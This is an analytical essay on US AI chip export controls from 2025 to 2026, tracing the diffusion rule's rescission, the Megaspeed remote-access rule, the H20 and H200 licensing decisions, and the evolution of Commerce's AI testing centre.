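In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. Officials feared that China was getting chips through third countries, so they created a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. They also introduced the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The rule took effect on 13 January, but according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies generally did not have to comply until 15 May. This left enforcement to the Trump administration.

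Some of the people who produced the rule had reservations. Estevez told The Wire China in 2026 that he "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors in that rule", though he thought its method was good. Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official who worked on it, said that selling more chips abroad makes it more likely that some will reach China, while selling fewer leaves buyers for Chinese companies to supply. These accounts are consistent with a compromise in which each department accepted parts it disliked, but there is far less public evidence of what each department wanted than there is for 2023.

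Nvidia attacked the rule, and Sacks wrote on X in May 2025 that it "MUST GO". Five days later, and two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS had only said that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but many reports treated it as already repealed. "It's still on the books," Estevez said a year later. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

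The White House gained in May 2025, when the new president made the simple choice to drop his predecessor's AI chip rule. The delay in repealing the rule is harder to explain. No senior official defended it, so the delay did not come from a fight over whether to keep it. An agency can announce in a press release that it won't enforce a rule, but to repeal the rule it has to issue another one and get all the required clearances. BIS had also promised a replacement and may have wanted to issue it together with the repeal, in which case any disagreement about the replacement would have delayed the repeal too.

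The delay created an unintended gap. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains how it arose. A hypothetical buyer, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, makes the explanation easier to follow.

1. From November 2023, an American supplier needed a licence to send this subsidiary advanced chips, because its parent company was Chinese. The requirement stood in section 744.23 of the export regulations.
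2. In January 2025 the diffusion rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement.
3. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the diffusion rule's new requirements. It did not move the old one back.

The supplier then had to guess how much of the diffusion rule BIS was ignoring. If BIS was ignoring everything the rule had put into section 742.6, the subsidiary could buy chips without a licence. If it was ignoring only the new provisions, the 2023 licence requirement still applied.

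Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington on 29 May 2026. Its writer alleged that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad without restriction. BIS responded with guidance two days later, on a Sunday. It stated that the 2023 requirement had applied all along and that its policy of non-enforcement had never covered buyers with Chinese parents. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) described the guidance as closing "an ambiguity created by the AI Diffusion Rule rollback".

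Officials spent the following week arguing over whether their own policy had left the gap open, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tech Times. Tech Times says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but the guidance came just over 12 months after the May 2025 announcement. BIS also left part of the problem in place. It told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they could keep using chips they already had until further notice, but Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it did not define the term.

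No department gained from the gap, and none seems to have planned it. The declared position throughout was that China should not get the best American chips. The gap came from how officials drafted one rule and then partly abandoned it, so routine explains it better than bargaining does. The quick repair supports this, since BIS closed the gap in two days with a single page once a memo had alarmed the White House and Congress. A formal repeal in 2025 would probably have prevented the problem, because its drafters would have had to specify where the older requirement now belonged.

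### The sixth draft

Meanwhile, BIS had drafted the promised replacement. By early March 2026 the draft was in its sixth version and ran to 129 pages, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*. It would have required foreign buyers to get American licences for advanced chips. The draft had left Commerce, a step that requires Lutnick's signature, and the budget office had until the following Thursday to return the results of the interagency review.

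A White House official then told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls". Another administration official called it "a very, very early set of ideas", although it was the sixth version and a cabinet secretary had already approved it. People in the chip industry were calling it "diffusion 2.0". Commerce withdrew the draft days later.

The evidence that BIS's officials defied the president is weak. They had Lutnick's approval, so they had not bypassed their own department. They could also cite the president's advisers. When Sacks attacked Biden's rule in May 2025, he accepted that foreign partners should "comply with reasonable security conditions", and a licence is the usual way to impose such conditions. The Action Plan had called for both wide exports and stronger enforcement against diversion. BIS's drafters put more weight on enforcement,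 while the White House official put more on exports. Trump's view seems to have differed from both. Axios described him as treating chips as a bargaining tool in talks with individual countries, and a general rule would leave him less to bargain with.

In 2022 NSC staff settled most of the differences between departments before BIS published anything. By 2026 few people were left to do that, so a disagreement could last through six drafts and surface only when the budget office circulated the text. The Wire China reported that Trump fired the NSC's senior director for technology in April 2025 and later closed the whole directorate. The State Department shut its office for emerging technology that July. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, found that the White House, the NSC and BIS lacked a well-coordinated technology policy and were pursuing two approaches to chips in parallel. The Wire China's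 sources said officials had written some major controls, such as those on chip-design software, without BIS staff.

The White House gained a veto in March, but no policy resulted. BIS did not get its licensing system, the chip companies did not get a formal end to the diffusion rule, and buyers abroad still didn't know what would replace the rule. The bargaining account predicts this kind of result. A president who followed the subject closely could have avoided it by telling BIS several drafts earlier what he wanted.

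### A Commerce rule that the Treasury wrote

On 15 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule on chips in foreign data centres. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the NSC had written the text and directed the work. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

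The rule came out of a public quarrel between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out computing power on Nvidia chips, and American officials suspect it of diverting some of the chips to China. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at the White House over his failure to act against the company. Two days later, Bessent said on television that the Treasury, Defense and State departments and the president's trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Nvidia's chief executive had resigned that week amid scrutiny of his company's ties to Megaspeed, so members of Congress and the press were already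 asking why Commerce had not acted.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, took Bessent's phrase to mean that only Commerce could impose the restrictions. Under the export regulations, however, a committee of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy officials, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, adds companies to the list by majority vote. If the Treasury took part, the three departments that Bessent named would have made up a majority of the five. If his account is right, either the committee never voted or Commerce, which chairs it and publishes the list, did not act on the vote. Bessent did not say which, and told the interviewer to ask Commerce about its "internal processes".

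Commerce disputes the charge that it did nothing. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), it said it had opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police the next month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal case. These steps are a reasonable defence of BIS's investigators, but they don't explain why the company stayed off the blacklist.

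The rule covers much more than Megaspeed. The May 2026 guidance dealt with chips sold to Chinese-owned companies, but a Chinese company could still rent time on chips someone else owned. Morrison Foerster sets out the main changes.

- A company needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
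- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, because officials think that diversion from these countries is unusually likely. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- Most of the diffusion rule is formally gone.

The Treasury and the NSC gained most. Bessent had no vote on licences and could not get Megaspeed blacklisted, so his department helped to write the rule instead. Commerce kept its legal authority to issue such rules under the 2018 export-control law. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that Lutnick formally determined that the five countries posed a higher risk. BIS will also handle the licence applications and the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. Commerce may have named who wrote the rule so that exporters would know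 where to direct complaints. However, the press release is Commerce's own account, and much of the rule amends highly technical provisions that BIS wrote, so BIS's staff may have contributed more than the release suggests.

Public pressure probably affected when the rule came out more than what was in it. Officials could hardly have written its 132 pages in the four days after a reported quarrel. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* shows that a small group of officials had started on the subject before November. The House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, so Congress might have acted if the administration had not. Bargaining explains the rule's release better than routine does, because the Nvidia scandal weakened the department that had been holding back, and the officials who wanted tighter controls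 had a text ready or nearly so.

The president's part is harder to judge. The NSC works for him, so a rule written at its direction may simply be his decision. But Trump talked about the dispute as if he were mediating it. He acknowledged the tension between the two departments, suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it." He left the same day for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. If he was right about Lutnick, the commerce secretary had put one of the president's aims, good relations with Beijing, ahead of another, keeping the best chips out of Chinese hands. A White House official had dismissed BIS's own licensing draft eight months earlier. The November rule is narrower than that draft, but it too makes foreign buyers in several friendly countries depend on American licences.

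BIS now has to carry out a rule that other officials wrote, with a licensing staff that had shrunk by nearly a fifth by early 2026. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The departments may also take 90 days to decide an application, not counting days when the clock is stopped, so an operator that applied as soon as the rule took effect could reach the deadline without an answer even if every department kept to the timetable.

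## Chip sales to China and a president who changes course

Officials fought over worldwide chip rules mostly among themselves, and Trump came in late or stayed out. On sales to China, he made the main decisions himself and reversed some of them within months. This supports a simpler explanation of the implementation gap than any theory of bureaucracy. If a president treats export controls as something to trade, he will tighten and loosen them as he bargains, and his changes will make even obedient agencies look inconsistent.

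If this account is right, each change at BIS should come soon after a new decision by the president, whether the change tightens or relaxes controls. A long delay after a clear instruction would count against the account, as would a new control that obstructed the president's policy.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay within Biden's export limits. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 there, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group that favoured a restriction. The group argued that the Chinese internet company Tencent had probably broken existing controls on chips for supercomputers by putting H20s into a data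 centre where it trained a large model. It argued that the AI developer DeepSeek had probably broken them too. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2025, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed.

Officials imposed the requirement by notifying one company, so they did not need to circulate a draft rule. They could relax it just as easily by approving applications. A control like this suits a president who wants something to bargain with, but it is unclear whether Trump chose it for that reason or how closely he was involved. Members of Congress later described it as his decision.

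Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in Washington in July. That month Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had "assured" it of licences. *Great Power Antinomies*, an essay in Phenomenal World (2025), credits Huang's personal lobbying with persuading Trump to drop the ban. On 2 July the Commerce Department had also lifted its licence requirement for chip-design software going to China, as S&P Global pointed out. An easing of trade relations with China could explain both changes, but Nvidia's lobbying is unlikely to, because Nvidia does not sell that software.

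In August Trump offered to allow H20 sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Bessent soon presented the arrangement as a model for other companies, according to Fortune (2025). But Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors late that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of a share and had not published a regulation requiring one. The government may not have published one because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. These limits would have given an official good grounds for refusing to draft such a regulation.

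The government did grant some H20 licences that August, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million under them, just over 1% of its H20 sales in the spring quarter. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the chips.

### The affiliates rule

BIS tightened controls again on 29 September 2025 with the affiliates rule, which extended its blacklist restrictions to any company that listed firms owned at least half of, alone or together. Until then, a listed company could often keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. Under the new rule, if one listed firm held 30% of a Shanghai distributor and another held 25%, American exporters needed a licence to supply the distributor, even though BIS had never named it. Exporters had to work out for themselves who owned their customers.

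In early October China's commerce ministry announced broad export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce at the end of the month, and on 10 November BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year. Lutnick later said the rule was part of the balance of the trade agreement, which is close to an official admission that the government had traded it away.

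The suspension is therefore strong evidence for the president-led account, but the rule itself is not. BIS issued it while the administration was trying to reach a deal with Beijing, which is odd timing if controls follow the president's negotiating needs. It is disputed whether career staff had warned against the rule. If they did, they saw the risk to the president's trade policy before his appointees did, which is the reverse of the usual story about bureaucratic resistance. If they did not, nobody at BIS judged the reaction correctly.

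### The H200 decision and the January rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200, a much more capable chip than the H20, to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the sales. Officials were already reviewing applications by 18 December, according to a Reuters report relayed in California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*. BIS changed the rule on 13 January 2026, and in its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), it described the change as following from Trump's decision. Previously it had in effect presumed that it would refuse such applications. Now it would consider each one separately for the H200, AMD's similar MI325X and comparable chips, on several conditions:

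- The exporter must show that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips available to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with the rules and screening its own customers.
- An independent tester in the United States must check the chips.
- Military users may not receive them, and the rule limits remote access by certain others.

The testing condition also made it easier to collect the percentage Trump demanded. Nvidia's H200s have to enter the United States for inspection before they go to China, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive. This is a tax on imports, whereas the Constitution bans taxes on exports. Officials may have wanted the testing for its own sake, but it also gave Trump's demand a legal form that the 15% share had lacked.

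BIS carried out this decision in 36 days, including the end-of-year holidays, but took about 18 months to repeal Biden's diffusion rule, which no senior official was defending. The same under secretary ran the bureau for nearly all of that time, with much the same depleted staff. The difference fits Krasner's argument that agencies drift mainly when the president is not paying attention.

### The case for selling, and the case against

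The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports Nvidia's defence that sales to commercial customers vetted by the Commerce Department would support American jobs. Huang made a more strategic argument to Trump, that the United States was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if China had none. Lutnick made the same point more crudely on television, saying that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Kessler defended the January rule by arguing that export controls should change as technology does.

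Others doubt that chip controls work well enough to justify the lost sales. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek, which built highly competitive models by using its computing power more efficiently. The paper recommends adding controls on who can use advanced AI through the cloud, without concluding that Washington should sell chips to China. It criticises both Biden and Trump for treating chips as a prize to withhold or bargain with. It also calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", which makes planning hard for countries such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

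Some opponents are from Trump's own side. Security experts and former officials from his first term wrote to Lutnick in 2025 that the H20 reversal was "a strategic misstep". After the H200 decision, members of Congress argued that developers were using that chip to build advanced AI with military applications. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports a further objection from Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In December, the month Trump allowed the sales, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million.

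The dependence argument and the military argument both assume that China receives the chips in large numbers. For most of 2026 it did not, so the policy has so far provided little evidence for either.

### What BIS approved

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export-control law to publish some of the normally confidential licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 (exactly 879,868, from December 2025 to May 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists approvals for seven buyers, totalling 572,000 chips.

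| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

Seven of the nine approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips, which suggests that BIS set a ceiling. If so, the ceiling applied to each purchase rather than each corporate group, since Tencent and ByteDance each received double that amount by buying from both manufacturers.

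Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, thought the totals showed that officials were selective, because they had approved about one chip in four. That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other 2.5 million chips BIS had refused and how many it was still reviewing. Applicants may also have asked for more than they expected to get.

Critics focused on the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes a former official, Chris McGuire, who questioned whether Commerce had conducted "any serious national security review". The committee added that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. But being on that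 list does not by itself make a company a military user under the export regulations, and some of the buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences. BIS replied that several agencies take part in licensing decisions. Mast's release therefore gives reason to suspect a lenient review, but it does not show that BIS broke its own rule.

### From permission to delivery

BIS marked the approved sales "Approved, not shipped" in tables dated 11 May 2026. Testimony and company statements help trace what happened before and after that date.

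- 24 February 2026. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
- May. The Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, and none had received a delivery.
- 14 July. Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but that "very few" H200s had gone. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that Commerce had also approved a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE and two other Chinese firms.
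- 17 November. Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in its latest quarter and had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia did therefore sell some chips to China, mostly after July. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, about a third of the 272,000 Nvidia chips in the table above. The sales made up only 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company has left Chinese data centres out of its forecast for the next quarter.

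Several things delayed the chips, and they fit different explanations. The first delay came before approval. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo, defending the process as strict, said that review and licensing had taken more than half a year, according to Inquisitr. The legal limit is normally 90 days. The president's personal decision evidently did not exempt the sale he favoured from the slow licensing that other exporters described. Part of the time went to writing conditions that the buyers could meet.

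BIS had little control over the later delay. Once it had approved a licence, the chips still had to pass through American testing and customs, and the Chinese government had to let them in. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead blamed the low sales on Beijing's refusal to authorise imports. By November the obstacle was Nvidia's own decision to stop.

A declared position is a promise about what the government will do, so licences are a better measure of its implementation than deliveries. Trump had promised to allow sales to approved customers, and by May BIS had allowed a great many, largely closing the gap between declared and implemented policy within five months. Deliveries had changed almost not at all, which might have led observers to conclude wrongly that American officials were ignoring the president.

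### How much Nvidia influenced

If company lobbying drove the policy, there should have been private meetings before each reversal and company wording in official texts, and Nvidia should have won on the questions that mattered most to it. Written submissions are a poor place to look for evidence of lobbying. When the administration asked for public comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested letting China have leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World. Four months later, Huang was making that kind of argument to the president in person.

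The best evidence of company influence concerns the H200 conditions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and its Republican majority published a summary, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). By that account, Kessler sent Teter proposed security conditions around early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits. He combined their views into one position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with officials from several departments.

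The summary does not establish which edits, if any, officials accepted, so the committee's heading, that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, goes further than the details beneath it. Kessler also had a practical reason to ask. A condition on how a buyer screens its customers is useless if no buyer can meet it, and Nvidia knew the buyers far better than BIS did. But BIS had put the seller's lawyer between itself and the companies it was meant to check, which left it dependent on a firm that would profit from weaker terms. The loss of the director responsible for semiconductor licences may have deepened that dependence.

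Teter also said that the Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to route H200 sales through two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Mast calls suspected smuggling fronts. When members asked about those reports, Teter questioned whether diversion within China mattered. Forkast, citing Reuters, reported in July that Maginfra had received approval to buy H200s. If Mast is right about Maginfra, BIS failed to screen out the kind of buyer that case-by-case review is supposed to catch.

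Nvidia did not get everything it wanted. The April 2025 restriction cost it billions of dollars, BIS approved only part of what the industry had asked to sell, and the more advanced Blackwell chips remain off limits to China. A weaker version of Blackwell was still under review in July 2026. Nvidia's access to officials also had limits. When Teter asked Kessler in 2025 about the investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, Kessler sent him to the enforcement officials, who replied that discussing an open case would be "highly unusual."

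Nvidia's account of its own conduct also needs checking. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Teter told the committee that he ordered the block in October.

### Trade talks, advisers and officials

Trade negotiations best explain the end of the chip-design software restriction and the suspension of the affiliates rule, changes that Nvidia had little reason to seek. They explain the H200 decision less well. If Trump had offered the chips as a concession, Beijing should have welcomed them, but it held up imports for months. The 25% charge also looks more like a way to raise money from Nvidia than a favour to China. But AsiaOne describes the licensing arrangement as negotiated between Washington and Beijing, so it may have been part of a wider exchange whose terms are not public.

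The influence of advisers is harder to isolate. Phenomenal World describes a White House divided between national-security experts and a technology camp under Sacks, with Lutnick sympathetic to the second. The first group lost ground as the National Security Council's technology directorate was broken up, starting in April 2025. The H20 reversal and the H200 decision both came later, as would be expected if advisers shaped the policy. But Trump chose who stayed, so the departures may have been as much a result of his changing views as a cause of them.

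The president's decisions account for most of the changes of direction from July 2025 to January 2026, and lobbying and trade talks both seem to have influenced him. Officials below him also mattered, though less. BIS's leaders decided how many chips each buyer could have, what a buyer had to prove and how long it waited. These details determined how far China benefited from the president's decision, and there is little sign that he took much interest in them. Career staff hardly appear in the H200 story, so it does not support the idea that they obstructed him.

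### Congress looks for a veto

Congress has affected sales less than either the president or BIS, though its members have tried to gain more control. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act. The act would give Congress 30 days to block individual chip licences, much as it can review arms sales, and would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Forkast and Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Senators later put it into the annual defence bill. Because Republicans held the House majority, the committee vote shows that the president's party did not share his position on chip sales.

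Members have had more success getting information. Besides Mast's release, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has told Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed. EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related Chips* (2026) reports that the White House at first directed Lutnick not to attend Scott's hearing, then relented. Scott has also asked for a list of every letter since January 2025 in which BIS told a company it needed a licence for a particular sale. BIS can issue such letters without publishing a rule, so the list may reveal controls that the president or his appointees imposed, or declined to impose, without the public knowing.

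## The US AI testing centre under three names

The Commerce Department can stop a chip sale with a letter, but its small unit for testing advanced AI models has no power to stop anything. The unit began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump has kept it through two changes of name. Its history gives some idea of what happens to an agency's work when a new president rejects the thinking behind it. If officials simply follow the president, the work should have changed soon after January 2025. If routine matters more, it should have stayed much the same.

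### The task lists compared

The department announced the institute in the same week as Biden's order of October 2023. Its announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), presented the institute as a way to carry out the department's duties under the order. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute stayed open because the department, not the order, had created it. It had no new public statement of its purpose for 134 days after the revocation, until Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *ICYMI* (2025) lists six tasks for the new centre.

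In autumn 2026 the centre took its present name, CAISSI. NIST still lists the six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of two references to its Information Technology Laboratory. The table therefore treats the 2025 and 2026 lists as one.

| Area | AI Safety Institute (2023) | CAISI (2025) and CAISSI (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
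| Advanced models | Evaluate them | Evaluate them under voluntary agreements, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Kept, in narrower terms |
| Standards | Standards for safety, security and testing | Security guidelines, and help for industry in developing voluntary standards | Kept, without the word "safety" |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Nothing | Dropped |
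| Outside researchers | Test environments for studying new risks and known harms | Nothing | Dropped |
| Foreign governments | Align work with allied institutes, including Britain's | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and ensure US dominance of standards | Reversed |
| Models from rival countries | Nothing | Assess their capabilities, adoption, possible backdoors and "malign foreign influence" | Added |
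| Other US agencies | Work with partners in government | Develop tests with named departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Spelled out |

The 2023 announcement is shorter and vaguer than the later lists, so some of the additions may describe work the institute would have done anyway. This explanation fits the change on foreign governments least well. In 2023 the institute was supposed to agree a common approach with allies, but since 2025 the centre has been supposed to protect American companies from foreign governments' rules.

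Staff did not follow the lists closely. Cooperation with Britain disappeared from the text, but NIST's record of the centre's output includes a joint test with the British institute under the first name and another in July 2026. The international network of such institutes, first convened by the Commerce and State departments in San Francisco, also continued, under a title that mentions measurement but not safety. Civil society disappeared as a named partner, but the centre later signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. The institute's task force for testing AI risks to national security grew from six departments and agencies to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST.

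Observers disagreed in 2025 about how much the first change of name meant. MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, who saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) called it a pivot between two visions of AI governance, one concerned with long-term risk and public accountability, the other with speed and competitiveness. The testing did continue, as Carson expected, but Carvao was right about whom the centre is supposed to serve. NIST's record supports Carvao's reading, as it shows no sign of the centre working on content authentication after the change.

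Routine explains some of this continuity, but the new administration also had uses for much of the old work. Its officials worried about cyberattacks and Chinese models. The centre's staff already knew how to test for cyberattack risks and could easily turn to testing Chinese models. Tasks that nobody in the new administration wanted did not last. The centre is therefore weak evidence that an agency can carry on regardless of the president, and better evidence that technical work survives a change of doctrine when the new leaders have their own reasons to fund it.

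### What a standards agency can do

Like the rest of NIST, the centre relies on voluntary cooperation. A developer signs an agreement and gives the staff access to a model, often before release. The staff test it for risks, such as whether it might help someone plan a cyberattack, and tell the developer what they found. The developer then decides what to do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. If the staff found a dangerous flaw the day before a launch, they could warn the company and other agencies, but they could not delay the launch.

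This lack of power probably helps the centre get access, because a company has less to fear from showing an unfinished model to people who cannot fine it. In 2025 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing and urged the administration to work with Congress on funding, CIO Dive reported. OpenAI has since asked policymakers for more money and support for the centre. Agencies with satisfied clients are harder to close, which may also help explain why this one outlived the order it was meant to serve.

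NIST also brings a habit of careful measurement, which AI testing needs. In July 2026 the centre and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a company network. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. With so few attempts, the true success rates are uncertain. By a standard calculation, a model that succeeds once in ten tries could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, which overlaps with the range of about 26% to 88% for a model that succeeds six times.

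The testers' other results make the difference much more convincing. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In tests on 41 software vulnerabilities, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. An earlier publication from the centre urges evaluators to state which statistical model they use to analyse results. Without this, a government could easily restrict or approve a model because of a few lucky runs.

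Transformer quotes the Commerce Department's mission, which is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", and reports that some members of Congress think this could conflict with the centre's concern for safety. When Lutnick announced CAISI, he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had no power to limit anyone. Growth and safety often fit together. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the centre's project to make AI agents both secure and "widely adopted with confidence", and buyers do tend to avoid products they distrust. The aims conflict when a test finds a serious fault in an American product that its maker is about to sell. No public evidence shows that the department has suppressed such a finding, but outsiders would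 be unlikely to know if it had.

The department can restrict a model, but through another office, BIS. Lutnick used powers that BIS administers when he imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. The centre's staff seem to have tested one of the models only days earlier, and Transformer found that their results had little influence on the decision. The centre can gain some influence through government purchasing, because it has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, evaluate AI models during procurement. Companies that want to sell to the government have a stronger reason to cooperate with the centre than those that only want its advice.

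### A very small budget

In February 2025 news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires, who had weaker job protection than longer-serving staff. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its employees were recent hires. It survived, and four months later Lutnick renamed it and gave it more tasks. Some experienced people left NIST, however, and CIO Dive reported concern that these departures and proposed budget cuts would reduce its capacity.

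The centre receives $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is about 4% of the $235 million Congress gave BIS for fiscal 2026, and about an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government computer systems. Both figures are right, but a two-year loan cannot sensibly fund permanent jobs.

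Even so, the centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer. They include Paul Christiano, a former head of model alignment at OpenAI, who became the institute's head of AI safety under Biden and still held that post in July 2026. The centre's budget is tiny by government standards, so each departure matters more than it would at an agency with thousands of staff. Its small size also makes it easy to move or ignore.

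### Four directors

- **Elizabeth Kelly.** Raimondo named her as the first director, with Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly left in February 2025.
- **Collin Burns.** The department chose Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, in April 2026. He lost the post after four days.
- **Chris Fall.** He took over that same month. On 20 July the department confirmed that he was resigning, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported.
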